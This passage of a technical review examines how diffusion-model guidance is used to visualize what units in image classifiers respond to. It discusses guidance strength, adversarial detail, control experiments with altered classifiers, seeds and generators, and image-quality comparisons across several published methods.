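In *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026) combined two guidance terms, each with its own strength. One acted on the noisy image and pushed away from what the classifier scores as typical of the class. The other acted on the predicted clean image and pushed towards the class. Raising the first term's strength increased recall and reduced fidelity, and raising the second's did the opposite. They also report that strong guidance on the clean prediction did not smooth the picture, whereas strong guidance on the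 noisy image does. EnergyDPS also guides on the clean prediction, so it might avoid this smoothing too. But their classifier was trained on noisy images, and their 256-pixel comparisons cover three classes with two images each.

### Turning up the strength with an ordinary classifier

Someone studying an existing classifier usually has only a version trained on clean images. Training-free guidance, which includes EnergyDPS, therefore gives the classifier the predicted clean image x̂₀ rather than the noisy one. In *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) tried this with several ready-made networks. At moderate strength, the images often stayed realistic but matched the target poorly. At higher strength, sampling became unstable because the guidance moved the image away from realistic pictures faster than the generator could correct it. Lowering the strength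 to remove artifacts didn't work either. They concluded that a setting that gives both realism and a good match does not always exist, especially for complex guidance networks.

They show example images but don't plot realism against how well the images match the target. One of their comparisons resembles the second kind of prior dominance, in which the activation stays low. They guided an ImageNet generator with an object detector so that the detector would find given objects in given places. With guidance through x̂₀ alone, the pictures were realistic, but the objects were of the wrong category or in the wrong position.

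Two additions helped. The first runs several steps of gradient descent on the predicted clean image to find the change that best satisfies the guidance network, then applies that change to the noisy image. This is close to the old pixel search, but with the generator's later steps as a safeguard. The second adds fresh noise after each step and repeats the step, up to ten times in the reported experiments, which gives the generator more chances to make the changed image plausible. Neither addition alters β, so the network under study can influence two images made at the same β to very different degrees.

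They also had to set the strength separately for each network. On the same time-dependent scale, it was between 2 and 10 for a network that scores how well an image matches a text, 100 for the object detector, 400 for a segmentation network and 20,000 for a face recognition network.

Later work has improved training-free guidance without removing the problem. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) noted that such methods had not yet matched guidance with specially trained networks, and reported gains of up to 20% on ImageNet from calibrating ordinary classifiers first. *ExpertGen* (2025) still described the guidance as unreliable at most time steps because the intermediate predictions are far from real images, and said that methods usually compensate with complicated optimization schemes.

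### When the activation rises and the picture stays the same

Strong guidance can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose the seed leads to a city street, and the gradient adds a faint pattern to the street that raises the sand channel to 15. The picture is realistic and the activation is high, so a viewer would conclude that the channel responds to paving. But the activation comes from the pattern, not from paving or sand. The same phenomenon produces adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly to notice but enough to alter a network's output. Ho and Salimans (2022) pointed out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that classifier-guided sampling can be read as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier.

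Small changes can do this because there are so many of them. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single brightness level out of 255 moves the activation up or down by 0.00005. If the effects add, moving every number one level in the direction that raises the activation increases it by 9.8, while choosing the directions at random typically changes it by about 0.02. Nobody can see a change of one level, and the gradient gives the favourable direction for each number.

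The generator removes some of this detail because it resembles the noise the generator has learned to take out. Augustin and colleagues found that their diffusion model strongly favoured meaningful changes over adversarial ones, and they relate this to earlier work that uses diffusion models to clean adversarial images. However, EnergyDPS adds the gradient after the generator's own update at every step, so whatever the gradient adds at the last step goes into the finished picture without further denoising.

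*Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) generated images from classifier gradients alone, without a diffusion model. An ordinary ResNet-50 was more prone than a noise-trained classifier to adversarial gradients, which improve the score without making the change the score is meant to measure. The paper also proves that noise-trained classifiers have smoother gradients, so guidance with an ordinary classifier needs more sampling steps to reach the same accuracy. Adversarially robust classifiers, which are trained on deliberately perturbed images, are less prone to adversarial gradients because their gradients tend to follow visible shapes.

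A realistic picture with a high activation is not by itself evidence that the unit responds to what the picture shows, because the realism can come from the generator and the activation from detail that viewers don't see.

### Checking what carries the activation

The easiest check is to change the image slightly and score it again. Shrinking and re-enlarging the image averages neighbouring pixels, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and cropping shifts the image relative to the grid on which the network pools its values. A picture of sand still shows sand after these changes, but a pattern that depends on exact pixel values loses most of its effect.

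The drop in activation needs a baseline, because these changes lower the activation of real photographs too. This is a particular problem for the sand channel, since compression also blurs real grains. Putting the unit's natural exemplars through the same changes provides the baseline. If the exemplars fall from 15 to 11 and the guided images fall from 15 to 10, there is little to worry about. If the guided images fall to 3, most of their activation came from detail that the photographs don't have.

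The change also has to be one that the guidance did not already account for. Augustin and colleagues average the gradient over 16 random crops of each generated image, with a little noise added to each. For a photograph of a finch, the plain gradient was noisy and not concentrated on the bird, while the averaged gradient was concentrated there. With ten times as much noise, the averaged gradient became too coarse to use. Averaging makes adversarial detail less likely, but it also makes cropping a weak test for their images, and compression would be a better one.

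Another check is to score the picture with a second network, since a pixel pattern tuned to one network often has little effect on another. Some adversarial patterns do transfer, though, particularly between similar networks. The check is easy for a class output, because any ImageNet classifier has a "fiddler crab" score. A hidden channel has no exact counterpart in another network, so a researcher can instead fit a linear readout of the second network to predict the channel's activation on ordinary photographs, then apply that readout to the guided images.

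A second network can fail to respond because it uses different visible evidence, so disagreement between the two networks doesn't prove hidden detail either. Augustin and colleagues generated images on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible, and many of the differences were plain to see. Smooth, cartoon-like objects received high confidence from an adversarially robust vision transformer and none from a standard one. One network labelled an empty wine glass "goblet" and another labelled it "red wine".

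For class outputs, Augustin and colleagues also looked for real photographs with the same visible content as their generated images. Those images suggested that a classifier built on CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, labels stone bridges "steel arch bridge". They searched LAION-5B, a very large collection of web images, for arch bridges, and the classifier made the same error on many of the real photographs. A similar search confirmed that spoons on wooden tables are classified as "wooden spoon". For "space bar", the generated picture showed the words "space bar" against outer space, and the search found few matching photographs. The same test can be used for hidden units. If the sand channel stays near zero on photographs of real streets with yellowish paving, the paving in the guided picture was not what activated it.

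### Guidance without a strength setting

Methods that optimize the generator's inputs, such as Augustin and colleagues' method, have no β, so the balance depends on how long the optimization runs, how large the steps are and what images the generator can produce. To compare classifiers, Augustin and colleagues ran 15 optimization steps, with a step size 100 times as large for the text vectors as for the starting noise, so the starting noise and the layout it sets probably change little.

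Stopping the optimization early leaves the picture close to what the starting prompt would give, and continuing raises the activation until it reaches the limit of what the generator can produce. The generator can produce a wider range of pictures than ordinary prompts do, because the optimized vectors don't have to correspond to any words. Saving the picture and its activation at every optimization step, including the start, is the equivalent of a β sweep.

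Augustin and colleagues compared their method with the "feature attack", an earlier method that uses no generator and raises a neuron's activation by changing the pixels directly. They chose neurons of a ResNet50 that earlier researchers had labelled spurious, meaning that they respond to the background and not to the animal. One is the "fiddler crab" neuron, which responds to sand, and another affects "prairie chicken" and responds to dry grass.

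The feature attack reached higher activations than the diffusion method, but its images consisted mostly of artificial patterns. It also usually lowered the classifier's confidence in the associated class, even though the neurons are supposed to support that class, probably because the patterns changed many other neurons that feed into the class score. In the diffusion images, confidence in the class changed sharply as the sand or dry grass appeared or disappeared. These images came from an optimization with an explicitly weighted penalty that kept the animal nearly unchanged.

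The two methods did not reach the same activation, so the comparison can't show which is better at a given activation. It does show that a prior can hide patterns that activate a neuron, because this neuron responds more strongly to patterns that Stable Diffusion did not draw than to any sand it drew.

### Courts, balls and the cap

Even when the activation comes from visible content, that content can change with the activation level. Zhou and colleagues ordered EnergyDPS images of one DINOv3 feature by increasing activation. Low-activation images showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often with no ball or only a faint one. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared and became prominent, while the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the top images would name the feature "tennis ball", while someone who saw the lower ones might choose "tennis court". Zhou and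 colleagues argue that looking only at extreme activations overstates one part of what a feature responds to and leaves out the rest.

This example covers one feature in a network with no class outputs. Another possible reading is that the generator draws courts because tennis balls often appear on them, and that the low activations come from a faint ball or a scrap of yellow. Real photographs of empty courts would settle this, since they should activate the feature moderately if it responds to the court itself.

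If the court does count, trying several values of β may still fail to show it. Suppose one in a thousand of the generator's images shows an empty court, with an activation of 6, and one in a hundred thousand shows a ball, with an activation of 16. All other images have an activation of 0. Under the tilted distribution, empty courts never make up more than 4% of the images at any β, because balls overtake them before either becomes common. A researcher who chose β to give a mean activation of 6, hoping to see moderate evidence, would get about 60% irrelevant images, 36% balls and only 4% courts.

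In EnergyDPS, Zhou and colleagues change this by switching the guidance off at any step where the activation of x̂₀ already exceeds a preset cap. They do this to keep occasional extreme activations from dominating the guidance and to avoid pushing the image further once it has reached the target. The generator then continues alone, and the guidance comes back on if later steps smooth away enough of the evidence for the activation to fall below the cap. The finished picture's activation can still be somewhat above or below the cap because the rule tests the blurred prediction. Reaching the cap also doesn't show that the activation came from visible content, since adversarial detail can reach it as easily as sand can.

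With a cap of 6 in the tennis example, guidance treats courts and balls alike, so the images show them in the generator's own proportions. At high β, about 99% of the images would show empty courts, whereas with a cap of 16 nearly all would show balls. Zhou and colleagues set the cap relative to the activation at which they compare methods, which they take from each feature's four strongest ImageNet images. Their main pictures therefore show the top of each feature's range. Several sets of images with different caps, from activations common in everyday photographs up to the highest, would also show the weaker evidence.

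## What changes when the classifier is switched off or altered?

A guided picture alone doesn't show what the generator would have drawn without the classifier, however well the researcher chose the guidance strength. To find out, the researcher can generate the picture again with the same generator, prompt and random noise, changing only the classifier's signal. This can mean switching the signal off, reversing it, or taking it from a different classifier or a damaged copy of the same one. Anything still in the picture with the signal off is not evidence about the unit.

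Runs with and without the change to the classifier must use exactly the same noise. With a deterministic sampler, reusing the seed is enough. EnergyDPS also adds fresh noise at every step, so a matched pair requires saving and reusing every draw. Otherwise the two images differ partly by chance, and a viewer may attribute that difference to the classifier.

### Switching the signal off

Zhou and colleagues compared guided and unguided images for one DINOv3 transcoder feature, number 81, whose pictures suggest heart-shaped patterns. They compared whole sets of images rather than matched pairs. They drew a reference set of 2,000 images and a second, independent set from the generator alone, then generated guided images at three strengths, again with 2,000 samples. They measured each set's distance from the reference set using the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses a standard network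 to compare the similarity of images within each set with their similarity across the two sets. KID averages zero when both sets come from the same distribution.

The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last column uses the coin-tossing bound from the sand channel example, assuming that the feature's activation never exceeds 20.

| Images | Mean activation | KID from the reference set | Least possible KL divergence from the prior (nats) |
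|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.00123 | 0.32 | – |
| Weakest guidance | 6.17 | 29.7 | 2.4 |
| Middle guidance | 10.28 | 49.47 | 4.3 |
| Strongest guidance | 16.17 | 64.66 | 7.4 |

Zhou and colleagues don't state the scale of their KID values. KID is usually well below 1, and many papers multiply it by 1,000, so 64.66 most likely means about 0.065. The ratios don't depend on the scale. Two unguided sets from the same generator differ by 0.32 by chance, and even the weakest guidance gave a value about 90 times as large.

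For this feature, the generator alone did not produce the activation. If the second unguided set also held 2,000 images, their activations add up to only about 2.5. Because the activation is effectively never negative, none of those images can have come near 6. The bounds in the last column are less certain, because a handful of images determine the unguided mean. If the true mean were ten times higher, the last figure would fall from 7.4 to 5.5 nats. A ceiling of 40 instead of 20 would lower it from 7.4 to 3.5 nats.

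Judging by the KID values, most images had probably already changed at the weakest guidance setting. If weaker guidance had produced the feature in fewer images and left the rest unchanged, KID would have grown with the square of the share of changed images, because it is a squared distance. At that setting, the activation was 6.17, or 38% of the top value, so KID would have been about 9, but the measured value was 29.7. The images may have contained weaker evidence of the feature, or guidance may have disturbed them in ways unrelated to it.

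KID can't separate these cases, because a distance from the prior doesn't show that the change is specific to the unit. Guidance towards any other feature, or a meaningless added pattern, would also move the images away from the prior. It would help to measure the KID between images guided towards feature 81 and images guided towards other features. A sham treatment would also help, in which the sampler adds gradients of the same size taken from a different image. If the sham images end up just as far from the prior, the distance mostly reflects disturbance to the sampling.

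Zhou and colleagues also generated individual samples of feature 81 at increasing strengths and compared each with a reference image using LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). This metric uses a neural network's features, weighted to agree with human judgments, to measure how different two images are. LPIPS rose with the activation. This result has the same limit as the KID result, since an image can move away from its reference in any direction. Both measurements cover a single feature, which is not from a classifier.

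They also repeated their fixed-caption experiment with a reference photograph in place of the caption, guiding the images towards pixel-by-pixel similarity to it. As they strengthened this similarity guidance, the images came to resemble the photograph, while the feature's activation stayed roughly constant. Whatever produced the activation in the last images was therefore small enough to leave them near-copies of an unrelated photograph.

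### When the prompt has already done part of the work

When a method starts from a prompt, the right baseline is the prompted image before optimization, since comparing against an unprompted image would attribute the prompt's effects to the classifier. Augustin and colleagues visualize neurons in the last layer before the class scores. They choose each neuron's starting prompt from the objects in its top five training images, testing each object on eight generated images.

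Before the optimization starts, the neuron has therefore influenced the result twice, through the five training images and through the choice among the objects. A full set of controls would include an unprompted picture, a picture with a prompt chosen for some other neuron, one with the prompt chosen for this neuron, and the optimized picture. Each step adds one kind of information, and the change in activation measures how much that information contributed. In the invented sand example, the beach prompt alone reached 12 and the optimization ended at 15, so the optimization contributed only a fifth of the activation.

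The results for real neurons in their appendix look better than that. They compared prompted pictures, top training images and optimized pictures for neurons of an SE-ResNet-D 152, a large ImageNet classifier. For two neurons from a group of four that all respond to some kind of water, the procedure chose the word "water". Pictures from this prompt activated the two neurons far less than the top training images did, but the optimized pictures activated them more than even the best training images.

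The prompt set the general subject, and the optimization found the kind of water each neuron responds to. The activations above the training maximum could come partly from detail that viewers don't see. Augustin and colleagues also chose these neurons to show that optimization is needed, and they aim to show only one concept per neuron, even when it responds to several. If a neuron responds to both sand and snow, including "beach" in the prompt will probably determine which of the two appears.

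Augustin and colleagues edit photographs so that a classifier assigns them to a chosen class, while keeping the background. They first try changing only the prompt, by writing a caption for the photograph, replacing the class name, and regenerating the picture from the same starting noise. Reusing the generator's record of which words affected which regions preserves most of the layout. When they changed "Walker hound" to "redbone", another hound breed, the classifier's confidence in the new class was 0.00, and optimization raised it to 0.99. For head cabbage and cauliflower, the confidence rose from 0.02 to 0.99. They picked these two cases because changing the prompt alone had failed, so the results show that the classifier's signal can help but not how much it usually does.

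In another case, the starting prompt outweighed the signal. Stable Diffusion didn't connect the word "Clumber" with a breed of spaniel, and the reworded caption produced an image of a human. Optimization recovered the photograph's background but not the dog.

### Reversing the signal and changing classifiers

When Augustin and colleagues raised and lowered the activation of the "fiddler crab" sand neuron, both runs started from the same photograph and differed only in the sign of the signal. A fixed preference of the generator for sandy beaches could explain why sand increased in one image, but not why it disappeared from the other.

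HiResCAM produces a heat map of the image regions that contribute to a unit's activation. For the four neurons that earlier researchers had labelled spurious, between 77% and 86% of the heat lay outside the animal. For four neurons that the same researchers had labelled as responding to the animal, the range was 31% to 50%. These figures exaggerate the background's share, because a penalty keeps the animal nearly unchanged and forces new evidence into its surroundings. The penalty applies to both groups, though, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

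A related test started from a picture of a fireboat and raised a combination of features that an ImageNet classifier associates with "great white shark". The water surface changed and the classifier's prediction became "great white shark", but the boat remained visible and no part of a shark appeared. If the generator had simply drawn what usually goes with the class, a fin would have been likely.

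Changing the classifier is a stricter test, since the class name and the starting picture can stay the same. For the disagreement images described earlier, Augustin and colleagues start from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name, then raise one classifier's confidence in the class and lower the other's. Their first pair was a standard and an adversarially robust version of a small vision transformer. Both usually labeled the starting pictures correctly with high confidence.

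Optimizing for the robust network and against the standard one gave cartoon-like pictures that kept the objects' shapes but lost their texture. Reversing the objective from the same starting picture gave richer texture and noticeably different shapes. The generator and the class name were the same in both directions, so they alone cannot explain the difference. The results agree with earlier research that used other methods and found that robust networks rely more on shape.

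The second pair was a vision transformer (ViT-B) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B). For "vase", ViT-B was much more confident about realistic pictures without blossoms, and ConvNeXt-B about paintings with prominent blossoms. Only ConvNeXt-B recognized colourful shower curtains as "shower curtain", and only ViT-B recognized grey ones. Only ViT-B classified a close-up of a cat's face with large green eyes as a tabby, while only ConvNeXt-B did so for a more distant cat without visible eyes.

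The objective rewards disagreement, so these pictures show that a classifier can greatly change the generator's output, but not how different two ordinary visualizations would look. Augustin and colleagues came closer to testing that by using one classifier at a time. They edited the same photographs into the same target classes with each of four ImageNet classifiers as the guide. The choice of classifier often strongly affected the result, even though the reworded caption gave all four the same starting picture.

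Similar pictures from two classifiers may mean that the networks agree, not that the generator dominates. Researchers looking for errors in the CLIP-based classifier, which calls stone bridges "steel arch bridges", first lowered the confidence of ConvNeXt-B, then replaced it with ViT-B and found the same errors. They explain that the CLIP-based classifier accepts a much wider range of images for each class than any network trained on ImageNet does, so the choice of ImageNet network for the contrast matters little.

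### How far a class name gets by itself

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) takes the last grid of features that a classifier computes for a photograph and trains an add-on network to feed it into a frozen version of Stable Diffusion, which then generates a new picture that should produce similar features. The prompt is the same for every image and names no object. The method allows a clean comparison between classifiers, although it is conditional generation rather than guidance, because it uses no gradient from the classifier during generation.

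They did this for three ImageNet classifiers and showed each set of pictures to all three. They also generated pictures from class names alone, with a prompt such as "a tench, which is a kind of cyprinid". The table gives the percentage of pictures where the judging classifier's top five guesses included the expected class and, in brackets, the percentage where its first guess was that class.

| Source of the pictures | Judged by ResNet50 | Judged by ConvNeXt | Judged by SwinV2 |
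|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 89 (68) | 92 (71) | 93 (72) |
| ResNet50's features | 87 (63) | 85 (60) | 87 (65) |
| ConvNeXt's features | 92 (72) | 94 (76) | 95 (80) |
| SwinV2's features | 94 (77) | 95 (79) | 95 (81) |

Pictures generated from full ResNet50 feature grids were slightly less recognizable than pictures generated from a class name. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the expected class is the prompted class in the first row and the classifier's label for the original photograph in the others. Still, a generator that can already draw a tench can score about 90% without any information from the classifier under study. High confidence in the right class is therefore weak evidence that a visualization reflects the classifier.

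The pictures made from features contain information that a class name can't supply, such as where things are. Pictures from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 features matched the original photographs closely, including their colours and fine detail. Those from ResNet50 kept the arrangement but matched colour and texture less closely. Neukirch and colleagues attribute the difference to the feature spaces. But each classifier has its own add-on network, so part of the difference may come from how well each add-on learned its task.

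Averaging the features over the grid discards location. With these averaged features, the expected class appeared in the top five for only 42% to 47% of pictures. The generator also needed much stronger classifier-free guidance to produce natural-looking images, at a scale of about 8 instead of 1.75. Because the classifier supplied less information, the prompt and the generator determined more of the image.

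### Damaging the classifier

An early experiment on damaged units used a generative adversarial network, not a diffusion model. Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, studied InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, after retraining it to recognize attributes of faces. To visualize a channel in its top convolutional layer, they searched the codes of StyleGAN2, which draws realistic faces, for one that activates the channel. The search began at the centre of the code space, which corresponds to a typical face, and a penalty kept it from straying too far:

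w* = argmax [ activation of the channel on G(w) − λ·‖w − ŵ‖² ]

Here w is the code, G(w) is the face StyleGAN2 generates from it, ŵ is the centre, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Smaller values of λ gave faces that looked more like caricatures.

They then ranked the weights of one channel by size, reversed the sign of the largest, then of the two largest, and so on up to 39, and made a new picture each time. Most of the edits barely changed the face, but a few changed it a lot. After the heaviest damage, the search could no longer move away from the centre and produced the generator's typical face.

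Pictures that barely change when the weights are edited suggest prior dominance, but the edited weight could instead have mattered little to the channel. Measuring the channel's response to real faces before and after each edit would distinguish these explanations. The final pictures are easier to interpret. The search found no image that raised the damaged channel's activation enough to outweigh the penalty, but it still returned a realistic face. Someone who saw only that picture might conclude that the channel detects ordinary faces. Checking the achieved activation and comparing the picture with the starting face would reveal the mistake.

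Randomizing the whole network is a more systematic form of damage. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a classifier's decision. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. A map that stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned. Some popular methods failed because their maps mostly traced outlines in the input image, which don't depend on the weights.

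In a guided visualization, the generator could play the part of those outlines, since it can supply a plausible object for any unit. The test would proceed as follows:

1. Copy the classifier and replace its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top.
2. Generate pictures for the same unit in the original and in each damaged copy, reusing the noise.
3. Adjust β for each copy so that guidance moves the pictures equally far from the prior, in nats.
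4. Mix the pictures and ask people to describe them without knowing which network each came from.

The third step is necessary because guidance strengths aren't comparable between units. If people describe the pictures from random networks as readily and consistently as those from the trained one, their descriptions are weak evidence of what the classifier learned.

The first stage of randomization, which changes only the last layer, is hard to interpret. The "fiddler crab" score becomes an arbitrary mixture of features that the lower layers learned, so a picture of recognizable objects could be accurate. Even a fully random network responds to some colours and textures more than others, so a faithful picture of its units might be a patch of green, while a crisp photograph of a dog would suggest that the diffusion prior supplied the content.

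Methods that choose their own prompt need the test run twice, once with the original prompt and once with a newly chosen one. Even a random unit has five training images that activate it most. Augustin and colleagues' procedure would list the objects in those images and start from a clear picture of one of them, so a meaningless neuron could have a clear picture before optimization begins. Comparing the two runs would show how much of the apparent meaning comes from the prompt stage.

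In the experiment with swapped colour channels described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues made a known change to what the classifier had learned, and the visualizations changed to match. This provides a positive control that randomization lacks, because a method can pass the randomization test simply by producing unstable pictures.

### Changing the seed

Neukirch and colleagues study what one part of a classifier's representation contributes by comparing pictures generated from the same seed. They split a feature grid into components that stand for different concepts, then generate one picture from the original grid and another with one component reduced to 25% of its value. Because the seed is the same, they attribute the differences between the pictures to that component. They repeat this with five seeds and take the median colour difference at each pixel, which keeps a change only if it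 occurs in at least three of the five pairs.

For ConvNeXt, photographs of the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, yielded three separate components. Reducing the first changed the sky and background, reducing the second changed the bird's head and breast, and reducing the third changed the branches and leaves. Reducing a component worked better than strengthening it, perhaps because strengthened features fall outside the range on which the add-on network was trained.

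The pixel-by-pixel median works here because the feature grid fixes the layout. In guided pictures of a single unit, the layout changes with the seed, so the comparison has to count visible properties instead of pixels. Each guided picture is paired with an unguided or prompt-only picture made from the same seed. If sand appears in every guided picture but in few of the others, it depends on the signal. If the horizon is at the same height within each pair but varies between pairs, its height comes from the seed. If palm trees are equally common in both sets, they come from the generator or the prompt.

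These pairs still can't show whether an effect is specific to one unit. That requires a grid with a row for each seed and a column for each unit. A pattern that repeats down a column is consistent for that unit across seeds, while a pattern that repeats along a row appears for every unit with that seed.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) visualizes features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, so its result concerns a generator's units, not a classifier's. The method first makes a starting image by strengthening the chosen feature during generation, then optimizes that image to activate the feature. The paper tests several strengths. At a low one, the starting image for channel 5 contained a house-like structure that looked like a meaningful result, but the same structure appeared for unrelated channels with the same seed.

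On its own, the picture for channel 5 would have suggested that the channel detects houses. The researchers caught the mistake only because they had used the same seeds for several channels. They saw this in weakly steered starting images, before any optimization, and chose a setting five times as strong for the channels. A weakly guided picture of a classifier's unit can mislead in the same way, because the seed mostly determines the image when guidance is weak.

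Their later results show two other ways a visualization can fail to depict its feature. One raw channel gave butterfly-like shapes at one denoising stage and noise that varied with the seed at two others. An SAE feature gave a clear human figure at two stages, with activations of 6.7 and 3.4. At a third stage, it gave a plain picture that resembled the starting image, with an activation of only 1.8. Many SAE features, including one for diagonal compositions, were consistent across seeds.

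Consistency across seeds is not enough by itself, though. Szabó and colleagues got similar pictures each time they repeated their face visualizations, but they warn that some traits that recur across many runs, such as the person's gender, can be artifacts of the optimization. All their runs began from the same typical face and differed only in the small random inputs that StyleGAN2 uses for fine detail. A shared starting prompt can produce the same false consistency in a diffusion method.

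The number of seeds matters too, particularly in a large network. Suppose palm trees appear in 40% of the generator's beach pictures, and a thousand units produce beach pictures for reasons unrelated to palm trees. With four pictures per unit, the number that raters saw in Zhou and colleagues' study, about 26 units would show a palm tree in every picture by chance. With eight, the expected number falls below one.

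## What changes when the generator is replaced?

A researcher can also keep the unit fixed and change the generator. If the activation stays the same but some of the image content changes, that content came from the prior.

Ideal guidance preserves the generator's relative odds among images with equal activation, so the mix of those images should depend on the generator. Suppose dunes and beaches activate the invented sand channel equally. If one generator draws nine beaches for every dune, and another, trained on aerial photographs, draws nine dunes for every beach, a viewer would see mostly beaches in the first set and mostly dunes in the second. Both sets would contain sand, which is better evidence about the channel than either landscape.

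Replacing the generator is a weaker test when the generators learned from similar photographs, because two models trained on holiday pictures would both add palm trees. The most direct data come from Zhou and colleagues, who used several priors to visualize the same features of DINOv3, which is not a classifier. Only one of their comparisons changes the generator alone.

### A prior made from average frequencies

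The weakest prior they tested is MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization), which uses no trained generator. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, start from the fact that any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to ripples a few pixels wide. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and searches only over the phases:

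φ* = argmax E[ s(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))) ]

Here r holds the average magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The search averages the activation over random changes τ, which crop the image and add a little noise. Fel and colleagues optimized phase because experiments on human vision had found that people recognize objects mainly by phase.

The constraint addresses a fault in an older method by Olah and colleagues, which also searches over waves but lets their magnitudes vary. Fel and colleagues used the older method to visualize the class scores of a vision transformer, making ten pictures for each ImageNet class. On average, the pictures had far more high-frequency energy than real photographs do. The older networks LeNet and VGG did not show this problem.

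Fel and colleagues describe MACO as free of any parametric image prior. It still has a prior in the sense used for the other methods, since it treats all images with the average magnitudes as equally likely and all others as impossible. That excludes most real photographs, such as a clear sky, which has weaker ripples than average, or a close-up of sand, which has stronger ones. But this prior doesn't favor whole objects or their usual surroundings, so if palm trees don't affect the sand channel, nothing steers the search toward drawing one.

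MACO can still produce adversarial detail. Fixing the magnitudes of a 256 × 256 colour image leaves about 98,000 phases to adjust. The constraint limits the strength of fine patterns but not their arrangement. Only the random crops and noise discourage patterns that depend on exact pixel positions.

Experiments that change only the classifier can partly separate a generative prior's contribution from the network's. Fel and colleagues, like Görgün and colleagues, object that nobody can separate the two, which is true of a single picture.

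### Three methods at roughly the same activation

Zhou and colleagues compared MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS on 100 randomly chosen, strongly activating features. DiffExplainer, Pennisi and colleagues' method, optimized five prompt vectors for Stable Diffusion 1.5. EnergyDPS used its ImageNet diffusion model. Zhou and colleagues tuned the methods to reach similar activations, then scored the pictures with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two automatic measures of image quality for which higher is better. The last row comes from a separate test with a generator trained only on faces.

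| Method | Prior | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | Average frequency magnitudes | 16.51 | 0.4228 | 4.4869 |
| DiffExplainer | Stable Diffusion, through prompts | 15.34 | 0.3259 | 6.7460 |
| EnergyDPS | ImageNet diffusion model | 16.20 | 0.5791 | 6.7821 |
| EnergyDPS | Face diffusion model | not reported | 0.4790 | 6.7421 |

The three reported activations are within about 7% of each other, close enough for a rough comparison, although an average over 100 features can hide failures on some of them. EnergyDPS had the best QualiCLIP score by a wide margin. On NRQM, it beat MACO by 2.3 points and DiffExplainer by only 0.04. The paper's text gets this backwards, calling EnergyDPS's NRQM score comparable to MACO's and higher than that of prompt-guided generation. The average ranking can also reverse on single features. On feature 9863, MACO had an NRQM of 8.16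 and DiffExplainer 3.89.

The baseline that Zhou and colleagues call MACO may not be the method that Fel and colleagues designed. Zhou and colleagues expand the acronym as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describe a search that changes pixels directly. If their code follows that description, their baseline lacked the original method's constraint on magnitudes. They also report high-frequency artifacts in the MACO pictures, which the constraint should reduce.

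A bigger problem is that neither quality score depends on the unit, so a sharp photograph of the wrong object would score well. Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of their benchmark because a generator that keeps pictures close to natural images will inevitably do better on measures of how natural they look. Scores for unguided samples would show how much of EnergyDPS's advantage comes from the generator alone, but Zhou and colleagues don't report any.

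The score depends on more than the generator. With the same ImageNet model, EnergyDPS had a QualiCLIP score of 0.72 for features from layer 5, 0.58 for layer 20 and 0.43 for layer 25, where MACO also scored 0.43. Guidance may damage the picture more for some features than for others. Zhou and colleagues don't give activations for layers 5 and 25, so weaker guidance at layer 5 could also explain part of the difference.

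A stronger prior does not always raise image-quality scores. *DEXTER* compares its method with older ones using CLIP-IQA, which measures whether an image is closer to the phrase "Good photo" or "Bad photo". A 2016 method with hand-made penalties scored 0.82, while the generator Nguyen and colleagues trained that year scored 0.74. DiffExplainer scored 0.89 and DEXTER 0.94.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the pictures' content by eye. DiffExplainer's pictures often differed from the top ImageNet photographs, while EnergyDPS's were closer to them. Some of that similarity could come from shared data, since EnergyDPS's generator was also trained on ImageNet, whereas Stable Diffusion was trained on web images. Their finding that EnergyDPS's pictures also resembled MACO's is better evidence, because MACO has no trained generator.

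### A generator trained only on faces

Zhou and colleagues kept the EnergyDPS sampler but replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained on 70,000 photographs of faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.5791 to 0.4790, while NRQM fell only from 6.7821 to 6.7421. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the samples and worsen the explanations, and that people should interpret any explanation relative to its prior.

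That conclusion is plausible, but these scores aren't enough to establish it. They show that the pictures looked somewhat worse, but not whether a viewer would have described the features differently. The face model also beat MACO on both measures and DiffExplainer on QualiCLIP, yet it would be odd to infer that a model trained only on faces explains features of general photographs better than a search with no generator.

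The missing activation values matter more than the small drop in quality. The face model may have generated ordinary faces that barely activated the features. It may have reached the target activation by adding candle-like or ball-like shapes to faces, or by adding detail that viewers can't see. Strong guidance may also have produced images that no longer resembled faces. The published numbers are compatible with all of these outcomes, and each would mean something different for prior dominance.

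One feature that Zhou and colleagues illustrate appears to respond to eye-like shapes. A face generator could activate it with a normal portrait, so a viewer might label it a face detector. Pictures from the ImageNet model might instead show eyes on many animals. This change in interpretation would show up if people described both sets of pictures without knowing which generator made them.

### What a generator can't draw

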